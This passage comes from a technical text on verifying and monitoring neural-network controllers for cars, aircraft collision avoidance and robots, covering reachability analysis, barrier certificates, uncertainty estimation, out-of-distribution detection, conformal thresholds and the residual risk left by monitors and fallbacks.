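A braking command may be in the acceptable set and still come too late. To rule out a collision, engineers have to analyse the network together with a model of the machine it controls. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that such a model typically consists of differential equations.

The analysis starts from a set of possible states. The verifier bounds the actions the network could take anywhere in the set, and the model gives every state those actions could lead to. Repeating this for $K$ steps gives the reachable set. If it contains no unsafe state, the machine is safe for $K$ steps from every state in the starting set.

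Each step adds some slack, and the slack can grow. Suppose the delivery car starts within 1 metre of the lane centre, and every second its policy removes half of the remaining offset $d$:

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - 0.5\,d_t.$$

After ten seconds, the car is within a millimetre of the centre. Interval bounds put $d_t$ between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5, and they allow both to push the car the same way. The computed range therefore grows by half every second and reaches 58 metres on either side after ten seconds.

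Verifiers can avoid much of this by tracking how the correction depends on the offset, as the linear bounds did for the two neurons. They can also cut the set into pieces. If they cut it again at every step into pieces 10 cm wide, the computed offset after ten seconds is about 10 cm. That takes 20 pieces here, but 20 pieces along each of five state variables would make 3.2 million.

A policy that remembers earlier camera frames has an internal state, whose variables a verifier must track along with the car's position and speed. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) assumes a controller without memory, in which nearby inputs give nearby outputs.

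Closed-loop verifiers have a separate yearly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers its latest round for neural controllers. The field is much smaller, with five tools and 12 benchmark problems in the 2025 round.

### Guarding the boundary instead

A reachable set covers a fixed number of steps. A barrier certificate can show that a machine *never* leaves a safe region, without following it step by step. It is a function $B$ of the state that meets three conditions:

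- $B(x) \ge 0$ for every safe state $x$
- $B(x) < 0$ for every unsafe state
- wherever $B(x) = 0$, the machine's own motion makes $B$ increase.

The machine can become unsafe only by crossing the boundary where $B$ is zero, but its motion there always carries it back inside. Suppose the delivery car steers back towards the centre continuously, so that its offset $d$ changes at a rate of $-0.5d$ per second, and an offset of more than 1 metre is unsafe. Let $B = 1 - d^2$. Its rate of change is $-2d \times (-0.5d) = d^2$, which equals 1 at the boundary, so $B$ is increasing there. A car that starts within a metre of the centre therefore stays within a metre of it.

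For a realistic car, the hard part is finding a suitable $B$. Qin, Weng and Gao (2022), in *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, trained a second network to serve as $B$ and accepted that it might fail on part of the boundary. They trained a steering policy by reinforcement learning, collected safe states from its runs, generated unsafe states around them, and fitted $B$ to separate the two. They divided the area around the boundary into small cells and checked whether the third condition held throughout each cell. They added any violations to the training data and repeated the process up to 587 times.

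| Simulated car | Speed | Share of the boundary certified |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model, no tyre slip | 30 m/s | 99.05% |
| Model with tyre slip | 10 m/s | 86.4% |
| TORCS racing simulator | 20 m/s | 91.14% |

Qin and colleagues call the result an almost-barrier function. It is more useful than a failed proof because it marks where the gaps are. Engineers can then train the policy further in those states or keep the car away from them. (Some use barrier functions at run time to block unsafe actions, which belongs with monitors and fallbacks.)

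The percentages measure the length or area of the boundary, so an uncertified share of 13.6% doesn't mean a 13.6% chance of leaving the road. That chance depends on how often the car reaches the uncertified parts, which could be never for a large part or on every bend for a tiny one. The certification also relies on sampled estimates of how the car moves. In the two harder cases, the barrier covers only the car's distance and angle from the path, and the researchers filled in speed and spin from the most similar recorded states. These results are therefore weaker than a proof from known equations of motion.

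### From verified actions to a collision probability

Worst-case proofs fail when other people's behaviour is uncertain. If a verifier allows another aircraft any acceleration within a range, some sequence of accelerations, however unlikely, probably leads to a collision. The verifier then reports the whole system as unsafe. Sydney Katz and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on the probability of a collision.

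They start by dividing the state space into cells. For each cell $c$, a verifier finds the set $A_c$ of all actions that the network could choose somewhere in the cell. Most cells allow only one action, and the method splits those that allow several until they are very small. The cells and actions then form a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action leads to several possible next states with known probabilities. The bound for each cell is

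$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i(a)} P(c').$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$, such as the other aircraft climbing, and $C_i(a)$ contains every cell that this outcome could lead to after action $a$. Any cell that contains a collision state has $P = 1$. The calculation repeats until the values converge.

Both maxima make $P(c)$ conservative. If an outcome with probability 0.3 could lead to a cell with a bound of 0.02 or one with a bound of 0.10, the formula uses 0.10, and the outcome adds 0.03 to the total. The true risk is at most $P(c)$, provided that the model of the two aircraft is right.

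Katz and colleagues applied this to VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely based on the part of ACAS X that tells aircraft to climb or descend. The state consists of the aircraft's difference in altitude, their vertical speeds, the time until they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and the previous advisory. Each of the nine possible previous advisories has its own network, with five layers of 25 ReLUs, which chooses the next advisory. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

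The model advances in one-second steps. The other aircraft accelerates upwards, accelerates downwards or holds its vertical speed, each with a probability of one third. The aircraft that receives the advice responds a second late, and 20% of the time it accelerates in the wrong direction.

A simplified version, in which the other aircraft always descends at 90 feet per second, shows how much the bound depends on the cells:

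| Cells | Computing time | Bound on the probability of a near-collision |
|---|---|---|
| 340,000 | 157 seconds | 1.0 |
| 2.3 million | 565 seconds | 0.372 |
| 8.9 million | 1,546 seconds | 0.0305 |
| 12 million | 6,336 seconds | 0.0268 |

The first bound is useless, since no probability exceeds 1. The network is the same in every row, so the improvement comes entirely from dividing the dangerous part of the state space more finely. Using the smallest cell size everywhere would have required 236 million cells.

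The full version took about ten days on nine processor cores. For encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft come close, the probability of a near-collision is at most 0.0605 from any starting state, and at most 0.0473 if both aircraft are flying level. The 0.0605 figure comes from a cell in which both aircraft are descending fast and the other aircraft is about 660 feet below. Simulated encounters gave somewhat lower probabilities, as they should if the bound is valid. The original table had nearly the same risk as the network under the same model, so replacing the table with the network seems to have added little risk.

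Six per cent is still high for an encounter between two aircraft. If an aircraft entered such an encounter once in 1,000 hours, the bound would allow six near-collisions in 100,000 hours. Part of the 6% comes from the deliberately pessimistic pilot and part from the remaining slack in the cells, but the bound doesn't show how much comes from each. Still, it limits the rate of harm for the whole loop, which is the form that an acceptance criterion needs. Early in the project, the method also found an error in the bounds used to generate the policy.

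The computation needed to prove a neural controller safe can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Verifying a controller with four continuous inputs took ten days, so the same approach won't work on camera images with thousands of pixels.

### Controllers that see through a camera

For a camera-driven policy, engineers also struggle to specify which inputs the proof should cover. They can write down the range of positions the delivery car might occupy, but no formula describes every image its camera might record there. If the proof had to cover every combination of pixel values, most of those inputs would be random noise. A proof about one photograph would cover only images very similar to it.

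*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the camera with a trained image generator. The generator $g(s, z)$ produces an image from the vehicle's state $s$ and ten numbers $z$, which represent variations such as lighting and road texture. The generator and the policy together form one network that turns $s$ and $z$ into an action. A verifier can then cover every value of $z$ instead of every possible image.

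The proof applies to the real camera only under an assumption. Let $h(s, \omega)$ be the real image in state $s$ and surroundings $\omega$. For every state and every possible surroundings, some setting of $z$ must produce an image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the real one:

$$\sup_{s,\omega}\, \inf_{z}\, \lVert h(s,\omega) - g(s,z) \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

The verifier allows for an error of up to $\varepsilon$ in every generated image. If the actual error stays within that bound, the computed reachable set includes everything the real vehicle could do. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes this assumption easier to satisfy, but it enlarges the reachable set and makes the proof harder.

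Ma and colleagues call the guarantee semi-probabilistic because it covers the worst case over images but only a sample of starting states. If $V$ of $N$ random starts pass the verifier, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the share of all starts that are safe for $K$ steps is at least

$$\frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

They used 2,000 starts. At 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.03, so even a perfect result would guarantee only 97%. The exact zero-failure bound from the section on testing would give 99.85%.

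The researchers tried this on a simulated aircraft taxiing, a simulated car following a lane, and a real one-tenth-scale car in a model city. They also trained the policies so that the verifier could compute tighter bounds. These policies had a higher guaranteed share of safe starts than policies trained with three other methods, and drove about as well.

The images were greyscale and measured 8 by 16 pixels. Training the generator took 20,000 labelled images for each simulator, and Ma and colleagues adapted the driving version to the model city with another 400. They list the low resolution and the small number of variations among the limitations. If no training image contained a puddle that reflects a lane marking, probably no setting of the ten numbers would produce one. The assumption would then fail on a road with such a puddle, but the verifier's result would still be 97%.

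The aircraft-taxiing problem in the competition table also joins a generator to a controller, and nine verifiers solved all 60 of its questions. For small images, then, the main obstacle is now showing that the generator can produce every image the camera will record, rather than the proof itself.

### What a proof leaves open

A verifier checks only the property it is given. In the lane-following experiments, that property was that the car stays in its lane, but a car can stay in its lane and still hit a pedestrian. A rule about pedestrians would need a model of how they move. If the model let them step out at any moment, no car driving past a busy pavement could satisfy the rule. If the model limited when they could step out, the proof would not cover pedestrians who stepped out at other times.

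The proof also depends on the model of the vehicle. The delivery car's offset halves each second only if the tyres grip, so a policy with a valid proof for dry asphalt may not have one for ice.

Computer arithmetic adds a smaller gap, because many proofs treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, $100{,}000{,}000 + 1 - 100{,}000{,}000$ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the format can't store 100,000,001. Subtracting first gives 1. A network adds thousands of products, and different chips may add them in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs.

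Ladner and colleagues met this problem when judging the violations that verifiers reported. They reran each one in a fixed software environment and did not penalise those that missed the output limit by less than 0.0001. They acknowledge that this makes the verdicts repeatable but does not settle borderline cases for every computer. Engineers can usually deal with rounding by requiring a margin. In the two-neuron example, the proved maximum is 1 and the limit is 1.5, so an error in the seventh decimal place makes no difference.

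Verifiers also have bugs. In the competition, eight of the thirteen gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid example of a violation. The winner made one such error and another tool made 955, which its author blames partly on a last-minute bug. The organisers hope to eventually require verifiers to output proofs that can be checked separately.

Supporters of formal proof can reply that testing in simulation depends on most of the same assumptions, including models of tyres, pilots and images. Simulation can miss a failure inside the model, like the low-sun crossing in the previous section, and a proof removes that doubt. A proof also makes the remaining assumptions specific enough for engineers to check against data. If flight records show that pilots move against the advice 30% of the time instead of the assumed 20%, engineers can change that number and rerun the calculation.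 They can do the same for a retrained policy, whereas they would have to collect test miles again from zero.

How far this reply succeeds depends on what it costs to check each assumption. Braking is fairly cheap to check, because every stop on a test track adds a measurement. The assumption about images is much more expensive, because it may fail only in rare scenes. An unsafe trip must either begin from a start that would not pass the verifier or include an image that the generator can't match, so

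$$\Pr(\text{unsafe trip}) \le \Pr(\text{start fails verification}) + \Pr(\text{unmatched image}).$$

By the same $3/r$ rule that applies to collisions, showing that the last term is below one in a million would take about 3 million trips without an unmatched image. These trips would be easier to collect than test miles because a human could drive them, and the recordings would remain useful after retraining, since the assumption is about the camera and the street rather than the policy's weights. But the trips would have to include the positions that the policy reaches, some of which are closer to the kerb than human drivers usually go.

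## Can a policy tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Tests and proofs apply only to the conditions they covered. When the delivery car leaves those conditions, the policy's output gives little warning, because a network is a fixed series of arithmetic operations that produces an action for any camera image. If the policy chooses among braking, cruising and accelerating, it computes a score for each and takes the highest, however unfamiliar the image is.

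Some policies output a percentage that looks like confidence. Suppose the probability of braking is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the output of a ReLU network. Far from the training data, the network becomes linear in any one direction, so $z$ usually keeps growing with distance. If $z$ is 2 at the edge of the training data, the probability is 88%. Ten times as far out, $z$ may be about 20, which makes the probability 99.9999998%. Because the percentage can approach 100 as the input gets less familiar, researchers compute a separate uncertainty score alongside the action.

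### Disagreement among several networks

Many of these scores use action values. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy, with later rewards counting slightly less. An ensemble is a set of $K$ networks that each learn these values from a different random selection of the same experience. Their values converge in states with plenty of experience but can differ in states with none, where no data constrain them, so the spread of their values can measure epistemic uncertainty.

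The data do not force them to disagree either. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that has never received a reward. Every network in the ensemble may then learn to output zero everywhere, including in states that it has never met, and the spread is zero too. Their remedy is to give each network a partner with random weights that training never changes:

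$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\,g_k(s,a).$$

Training keeps $g_k$ fixed and adjusts only the network $f_k$ until their sum fits the data. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the random part. Suppose the right value in a familiar state is 10, and the random parts of two members are 4 and −2. Training then moves the first member's $f$ to 6 and the second's to 12, so both sums are 10. In an unfamiliar state, the random parts might be −3 and 5 while $f$ gives 7 and 11. The sums are then 4 and 16, so the members clearly disagree. Osband and colleagues proved that a version of this method gives exactly the right uncertainty for linear models with Gaussian noise, but the support for neural networks comes from experiments.

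To use the spread, developers set a limit $\sigma_e^2$ on the variance:

$$\pi(s) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_a \frac{1}{K}\sum_k Q_k(s,a) & \text{if } \mathrm{Var}_k[Q_k(s,a)] < \sigma_e^2 \\ \pi_{\text{backup}}(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The car takes the action with the highest average value if the networks agree closely enough about it, and otherwise hands over to a simpler backup policy.

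In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained ten such networks to drive a simulated truck on a one-way highway. They divided the standard deviation of the values by their mean. In familiar traffic, this ratio settled at about 0.01, so they set the limit at 0.02 and tested situations missing from training. With an oncoming vehicle, the ratio was above 0.2. With a stationary vehicle in the truck's lane, the ratio passed the limit as soon as the vehicle came within sensor range, and the truck braked in time. A policy without an ensemble braked too late and collided. The ensemble's average values also favoured keeping the speed, so the uncertainty limit prevented the collision.

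In a third situation, the ratio was closer to the limit. A car approached from behind at 55 m/s, when no car in training had gone faster than 35 m/s. The ratio for changing lanes into its path was just over 0.025. A slightly looser limit, such as 0.03, might have let the truck pull out.

### Dropout

Training and running ten networks takes a lot of computation. Dropout sampling needs only one network, and *Beyond Static Datasets* (2026) describes it as an approximation that takes less computation. Developers train the network while randomly switching off some of its units at each step. In use, they run it several times on the same input, with different units off each time, and use the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate.

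Osband and colleagues object that this spread need not shrink as data accumulate. For example, if a network has a single unit that is switched off half the time and should always output 10, the best weight is 10, because the weight has no effect when the unit is off. The network then outputs 10 and 0 equally often, whether the developers trained it on ten examples or on a million copies of them. The researchers call their general version of this result "somewhat contrived", and a spread that never shrinks to zero can still be larger for unfamiliar inputs. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) combined five networks with four dropout samples each in a controller for an electricity grid. The epistemic score was clearly higher in every unfamiliar setting tested, but it rose less consistently when simulated attackers altered the sensor readings.

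### Chance on the road

If a parked van hides a side street, a car may be about to pull out, and more training will not remove that uncertainty. The members of an ensemble can therefore agree perfectly on the average outcome while the actual outcome remains uncertain. To capture this aleatoric uncertainty, developers train a network to output the whole distribution of returns, where a return is the total reward from now on. One method has the network estimate quantiles. For the 10% quantile, which the return falls below one time in ten, training penalises overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates.

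This spread and ensemble disagreement measure quite different things, as Osband and colleagues illustrate with a coin. After 5,000 heads and 5,000 tails, the chance of heads is almost certainly close to a half (the standard deviation is about 0.005). But the distribution of outcomes is still split evenly between heads and tails, and more flips will not change that.

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, combined both measures for a simulated truck crossing a junction with a blocked view. One situation shows what the return distribution adds. A car on the crossing road has slowed behind another car that turned off. It will probably turn too, so going ahead has the highest expected return, but there is a small chance that it will drive straight on and hit the truck. The estimated variance of the return was 12, and any limit below that made the truck wait. In the table,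 the limits are standard deviations, on a scale where a successful crossing earns 10 points and a collision costs 10:

| Policy in dense, familiar traffic | Collisions | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no uncertainty estimate | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Both estimates, no limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Aleatoric limit of 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Aleatoric limit of 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Aleatoric limit of 1.5 and epistemic limit of 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

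The epistemic limit removed the last collisions even in traffic like that used in training, with a delay of only 1.7 seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some collisions arise from situations so rare in training that the networks still disagree about them. Each policy drove 1,000 test trips, so zero collisions shows only that the collision rate is below about 0.3%. The simulated cars also did not react to the truck, which made collisions more frequent than they would be with drivers who brake.

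The researchers then raised the top speed of the crossing cars from 15 m/s to as much as 25 m/s. Collisions increased sharply without an epistemic limit. A strict limit kept them close to zero, but more trips ran out of time because the truck kept waiting. The size of the random part ($\beta$) and the number of networks made little difference in familiar traffic, but determined how well the ensemble detected the faster cars. A developer who tested only in familiar traffic could therefore approve an ensemble that fails to detect unfamiliar traffic.

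### Distance from the training data

Another approach ignores the policy's values and measures how unusual the input is. The Mahalanobis distance compares an input $x$ with the average $\mu$ of the training inputs, and takes into account how the inputs vary together, through their covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$z = (x-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu).$$

Suppose the delivery car leaves longer gaps at higher speeds, with a correlation of 0.9. A speed and a gap both two standard deviations above average score 4.2. The same speed with a gap two standard deviations below average scores 80, although neither reading is strange by itself.

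This formula doesn't work well directly on camera images because they have too many pixels. Developers can instead train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the kind of image it trained on, so an image it rebuilds badly is probably unlike its training images.

Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried a probabilistic version of this on a simulated warehouse vehicle. The policy learned to drive around blue and dark red obstacles, and the autoencoder trained on 20,000 images of the same warehouse. The researchers then added green obstacles of other shapes, ran the vehicle for about 70 trips, and computed the uncertainty score for the last image of each trip. Some crashes had high scores and very few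 crash-free trips did, but other crashes had low scores. The experiment doesn't show whether, in those cases, the vehicle hit a wall, the policy failed at something that more training would have fixed, or the autoencoder missed a green obstacle. It also doesn't show whether the alarm would have come early enough, since the researchers scored only the final images.

The rebuilt images also lost much of the floor's texture. That did no harm in this warehouse, but Schmoeller Roza and colleagues note that it would matter if the danger were oil on the floor or a large crack.

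Distance from the training data also has no direct link to danger. A shop front in a new colour may be further from the training images than a child in a grey coat against a grey wall. Osband and colleagues point out more generally that a measure of how often a state has occurred doesn't take the task into account, so it can't separate differences that matter from those that don't.

### When several actions are equally good

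Disagreement is a less reliable sign of error in an ensemble of policies than in an ensemble of classifiers, because a situation can have more than one right action. If a bollard stands in the middle of a wide lane, half the policies may steer left and half right, and all of them may be correct. A photograph usually has only one right label, so disagreement among classifiers suggests that something is wrong.

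Disagreement between networks is less misleading when it is measured on action values than on votes for actions. If left and right are equally good, the votes may split, but well-trained networks give both actions nearly the same value, and the spread of each value across the networks stays small. But only the actions are available if the policy was trained by imitation, and so has no action values, or if its supplier doesn't let anyone else read them.

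Eilers and colleagues developed a score for that situation. They count how many members of the ensemble choose each action and take the variance of the counts. With ten members and four possible actions, some invented votes give:

| Votes for the four actions | Variance of the counts |
|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 18.75 |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 6.25 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.25 |

A *low* variance means high uncertainty, because it occurs when the votes are spread evenly. An alarm that sounds below 7 catches the confused votes in the last row, but it also sounds when the two ways round the bollard are equally good.

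Their correction compares the situation with the nearest familiar one. They replace the unknown obstacle with a known one in the same place, collect the votes again, and subtract:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{familiar}} - \mathrm{Var}_{\text{unfamiliar}}.$$

If the votes are 5 and 5 with either obstacle, $\Delta$ is zero and no alarm sounds. If the votes are 5 and 5 with the known obstacle but 3, 3, 2 and 2 with the unknown one, $\Delta$ is 6. The subtraction removes the disagreement already present with the known obstacle and leaves the part that the unknown obstacle caused.

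They tested this on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. Each policy trained for a million steps, with ten obstacles placed at random, and could move up, down, left or right. In the test, a line of known obstacles ran through the middle, with the goal at its end. Without the correction, the votes looked uncertain along the diagonals towards the goal, where a horizontal step and a vertical step are equally good. The researchers then added one obstacle of an unknown kind and went through every combination of its position and the agent's. They counted a miss when the agent would hit the unknown obstacle without an alarm, and tuned the settings so that both estimators gave about the same share of false alarms:

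| | No estimator | Votes only | Votes with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 0.0416 | 0.00386 | 0.00245 |
| False alarms | none | 11.5% | 11.2% |

These figures imply that the corrected estimator has 17 times fewer misses than using no estimator and 1.6 times fewer than using votes alone. The paper's text gives these factors as about 20 and 1.75, which its table doesn't support. Either way, most of the improvement comes from the ensemble, with a smaller gain from the subtraction.

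The averages give every position equal weight, but a moving agent visits some squares much more often than others. The false alarms are also frequent. If 11% of the delivery car's decisions set off a false alarm, one would sound about every second.

A harder problem is that the subtraction requires knowing which object is unfamiliar and what to replace it with. The researchers knew both in the gridworld. On the street, a program that could identify the rain cape as the unfamiliar object would already have solved most of the detection problem. Eilers and colleagues leave finding a suitable familiar case to future research.

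### How the estimators compare

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on simulated Moon landings. It fitted each detector to 30 normal flights, then introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way through new flights. Its main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen faulty moment than to a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

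| Detector | What raises the score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | The next state differs from what the last state and action predict | 0.874 |
| Time-series features | Unusual patterns over a stretch of time | 0.839 |
| Density estimate | Few training states nearby | 0.730 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Networks predict different next states | 0.720 |
| Autoencoder | Poor reconstruction | 0.705 |
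| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the training average | 0.649 |

The remaining two detectors did about as well as chance. One had looked good at first only because its scores changed between the start and end of every flight, including normal ones. Mittag and colleagues found this by comparing faulty and normal flights at the same points in flight.

The averages combine very different results for different faults. The best score was 0.999 for added sensor noise, but 0.697 when the recorded observations arrived up to ten steps late. It was lowest, at 0.636, for a fault that changed the spacecraft's motion only when the main engine fired. The last two faults leave individual states looking normal, so a detector that examines one state at a time has little evidence of them.

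If the scores for normal and faulty moments followed two bell curves of equal width, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.874 would catch only about 24% of the faulty moments while raising one false alarm per 100 normal moments. The benchmark used one policy and one simple simulator, so the ranking may not carry over to a car with cameras.

Other comparisons also show that the choice of method matters, but they disagree on which is best. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) tested methods on a simulated four-legged robot whose weight differed from that in training. The paper's own method detected the change consistently, two rival methods detected it inconsistently, and two others failed to detect it. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine scores for detecting failures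 in robot arms that learned by imitation. Scores from specially trained networks mostly worked better than scores calculated directly from the planned actions, and the best was the paper's own estimate of how unusual an observation is. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a score for unfamiliar observations with one for the spread of the proposed actions.

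Xu and colleagues also show that a policy can succeed in an unfamiliar situation. They tested a robot that had learned to fold a towel, starting with the towel crumpled and a blue spatula beside it, neither of which had occurred in training. The robot usually failed, but sometimes folded the towel correctly. Failures in familiar situations are common too. In an ordinary version of another task, a policy for putting a square on a peg let the square slip early or late, set it down tilted, or never picked it up.

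### A threshold with a guarantee

Every score needs a threshold, and conformal prediction is a way to set one with a known error rate. Developers collect scores from $n$ calibration cases that played no part in training. They choose an error level $\alpha$, sort the scores, and use as the threshold the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

counting from the lowest and rounding up.

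The method requires the old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, so the chance that it lands above the threshold is at most $\alpha$. No other property of the scores matters, so the guarantee holds even if the score is useless, though the alarms then carry no information.

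*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) takes the highest score from each of 19 successful runs and sets $\alpha = 0.05$. The formula gives $k = 20 \times 0.95 = 19$, so the threshold is the highest of these 19 scores. A new successful run has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding it.

With 18 runs, the formula gives $19 \times 0.95 = 18.05$, which rounds up to 19. There is no 19th score, so only an infinite threshold satisfies the guarantee, and with that threshold the alarm never goes off.

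 In general, the smallest error level with a usable threshold is $1/(n+1)$, so a level of one in a million takes 999,999 calibration cases.

The same limit applies when developers use conformal prediction to choose actions. The policy can list every action whose score is below the threshold, and this list is guaranteed to leave out the right action in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of cases. With $\alpha$ at one in a million and only 10,000 calibration cases, the only list that satisfies the guarantee contains every possible action. Conformal prediction therefore needs far more data to be useful at such a small $\alpha$, just as road testing needs about 3 million trips without a failure to support a claim of one failure in a million trips.

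The conformal figure is one million rather than three million because the conformal guarantee is weaker, holding only on average over possible calibration sets and new cases. With 19 runs and a 5% level, there is a 14% chance that the developers drew a calibration set that gives a true false-alarm rate above 10%. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 5%, they would need 59 runs, as in the earlier table of robot trials.

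The false-alarm rate is also an average over conditions. If 5% of trips are in the rain, a rate of 1% on dry trips and 81% on wet ones averages to 5%.

The more important limitation for safety is that the guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. Xu and colleagues and the surgical study calibrate on successful runs, so the guarantee limits only false alarms. To limit misses to 5%, developers would need to calibrate on at least 19 failures and set the threshold low enough to catch all of them. For a miss rate of one in a million, they would need about a million failures. Future failures would also have to be exchangeable with those used for calibration, which a new kind of failure is not.

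Exchangeability is hard to maintain in a closed loop. Successive camera frames resemble each other, which is why the surgical study uses one score per run. Retraining the policy or driving on a new street changes the states the policy reaches, so the old calibration scores no longer apply. An out-of-distribution input violates exchangeability by definition.

### How much a score should change the estimate of risk

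A score can be used as a probability only if it is calibrated. If the car assigns a 10% risk to 1,000 actions, about 100 of them should be unsafe. Mittag and colleagues warn that neither ensemble disagreement nor reconstruction error is a calibrated probability. Checking calibration at a stated risk of one in a million would again take millions of cases. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a display that always showed the fleet's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but would never warn of a dangerous action.

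Schmoeller Roza and colleagues suggest using the score as an upper bound instead. If the chance that a state is out-of-distribution is 30%, the risk of a failure caused by unfamiliarity should be below 30%. This bound is sound if the 30% is calibrated, but it covers only failures caused by unfamiliarity. Suppose the reward doesn't penalize the delivery car for passing too close to cyclists in its sensor's blind spot. Ten networks trained with that reward will all rate passing as acceptable, and the state will be familiar, so both kinds of score will be low.

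The gridworld figures give a rough idea of how informative an alarm is. With the subtraction, the estimator flagged about 94% of the moves that would have hit the unknown obstacle, with false alarms in about 11% of cases. Suppose a detector on the delivery car flagged 94% of unsafe actions and 11% of safe ones, and one action in a million was unsafe. An alarm would raise the probability that the action was unsafe to about 8.5 in a million, so nearly every alarm would be false. If there were no alarm, the probability would fall to about one in 15 million.

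A 15-fold reduction in risk is useful, but it depends almost entirely on the detector catching 94% of unsafe actions. If it caught only half, the absence of an alarm would lower the risk by less than a factor of two. The share caught has to be measured on the kinds of unsafe actions the car will actually take, including those in familiar states. A high score is good evidence that the input is unusual or that the training data didn't determine the answer, and weaker evidence that the action is unsafe. A low score supports a claim of safety only to the extent that someone has measured how often unsafe actions receive low scores.

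Developers can use the scores without any such measurement when they decide what to train on next. Hoel and colleagues think this may be more important than raising alarms, since developers can put situations with high scores straight into the simulator. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty during training to make a policy more cautious only where its estimate of danger is both high and poorly supported. On a simulated car that presses buttons among hazards, the average reward rose from 5.1 with an ordinary danger estimate to 6.4, while the safety penalty stayed about the same (6.0 in both cases). A mistaken score wastes some training in this use, whereas on the street it can leave an unsafe action without an alarm.

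## How much risk do a monitor and a fallback remove?

An alarm makes the delivery car safer only if the car then does something better than what the policy proposed. A monitor is a separate component that watches the policy and raises the alarm, and a fallback is the simpler action or controller that then takes over. For example, the monitor might compare an uncertainty score with a threshold, and the fallback might brake the car to a stop. Harm can still occur if the monitor misses an unsafe action, the fallback fails after a correct alarm, or the fallback hurts someone after a false alarm.

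### The rate of harm that remains

Let $u$ be the number of unsafe actions per hour, and assume that each would cause harm if nothing intervened. The miss rate $m$ is the share of them that the monitor does not flag in time. After a correct alarm, the fallback fails to prevent harm with probability $f$. The monitor also raises $a$ false alarms an hour, and the response to each does harm with probability $h$. The remaining rate of harm is

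$$R = um + u(1-m)f + ah.$$

Suppose the policy takes one unsafe action per 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 6% of unsafe actions. The fallback fails in 5% of true alarms. The monitor also raises one false alarm an hour, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of harm.

| Source of harm | Calculation | Harms per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Missed unsafe actions | 0.001 × 0.06 | 60 |
| Correct alarms, but the fallback fails | 0.001 × 0.94 × 0.05 | 47 |
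| False alarms | 1 × 0.00001 | 10 |
| Total | | 117 |

Without a monitor there would be 1,000 harms per million hours, so the monitor and fallback together reduce harms about 8.5-fold. Based on the miss rate alone, the reduction would be 17-fold, but with this fallback and this many false alarms, the monitor would have to miss nothing to achieve that.

The false-alarm term doesn't shrink when the policy improves. If retraining cut unsafe actions to one per 100,000 hours, the policy would cause 10 harms per million hours alone and 11 with the monitor. The monitor helps only if $u(1-m)(1-f)$ is greater than $ah$, which here requires more than one unsafe action per 89,000 hours. A better policy therefore needs a monitor with fewer or less harmful false alarms.

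The same formula can set the alarm threshold. Catching another 1% of the original policy's unsafe actions would prevent 9.5 harms per million hours, and each extra false alarm per hour would cause 10 more. A more sensitive threshold therefore reduces total harm only if it adds fewer than 0.95 false alarms per hour for each extra 1% caught.

These terms can also affect each other. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can train operators to ignore alerts. If a person has to carry out the fallback, a higher $a$ may therefore raise $f$.

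### Alarms that come too late

An alarm counts as a catch only if the car can still reach a safe state. With the braking assumed earlier, the delivery car needs about 16 metres to stop from 40 km/h. If the alarm comes when a pedestrian is 12 metres ahead, the car hits her at about 24 km/h. The alarm makes her injury less severe, but it still counts as a miss.

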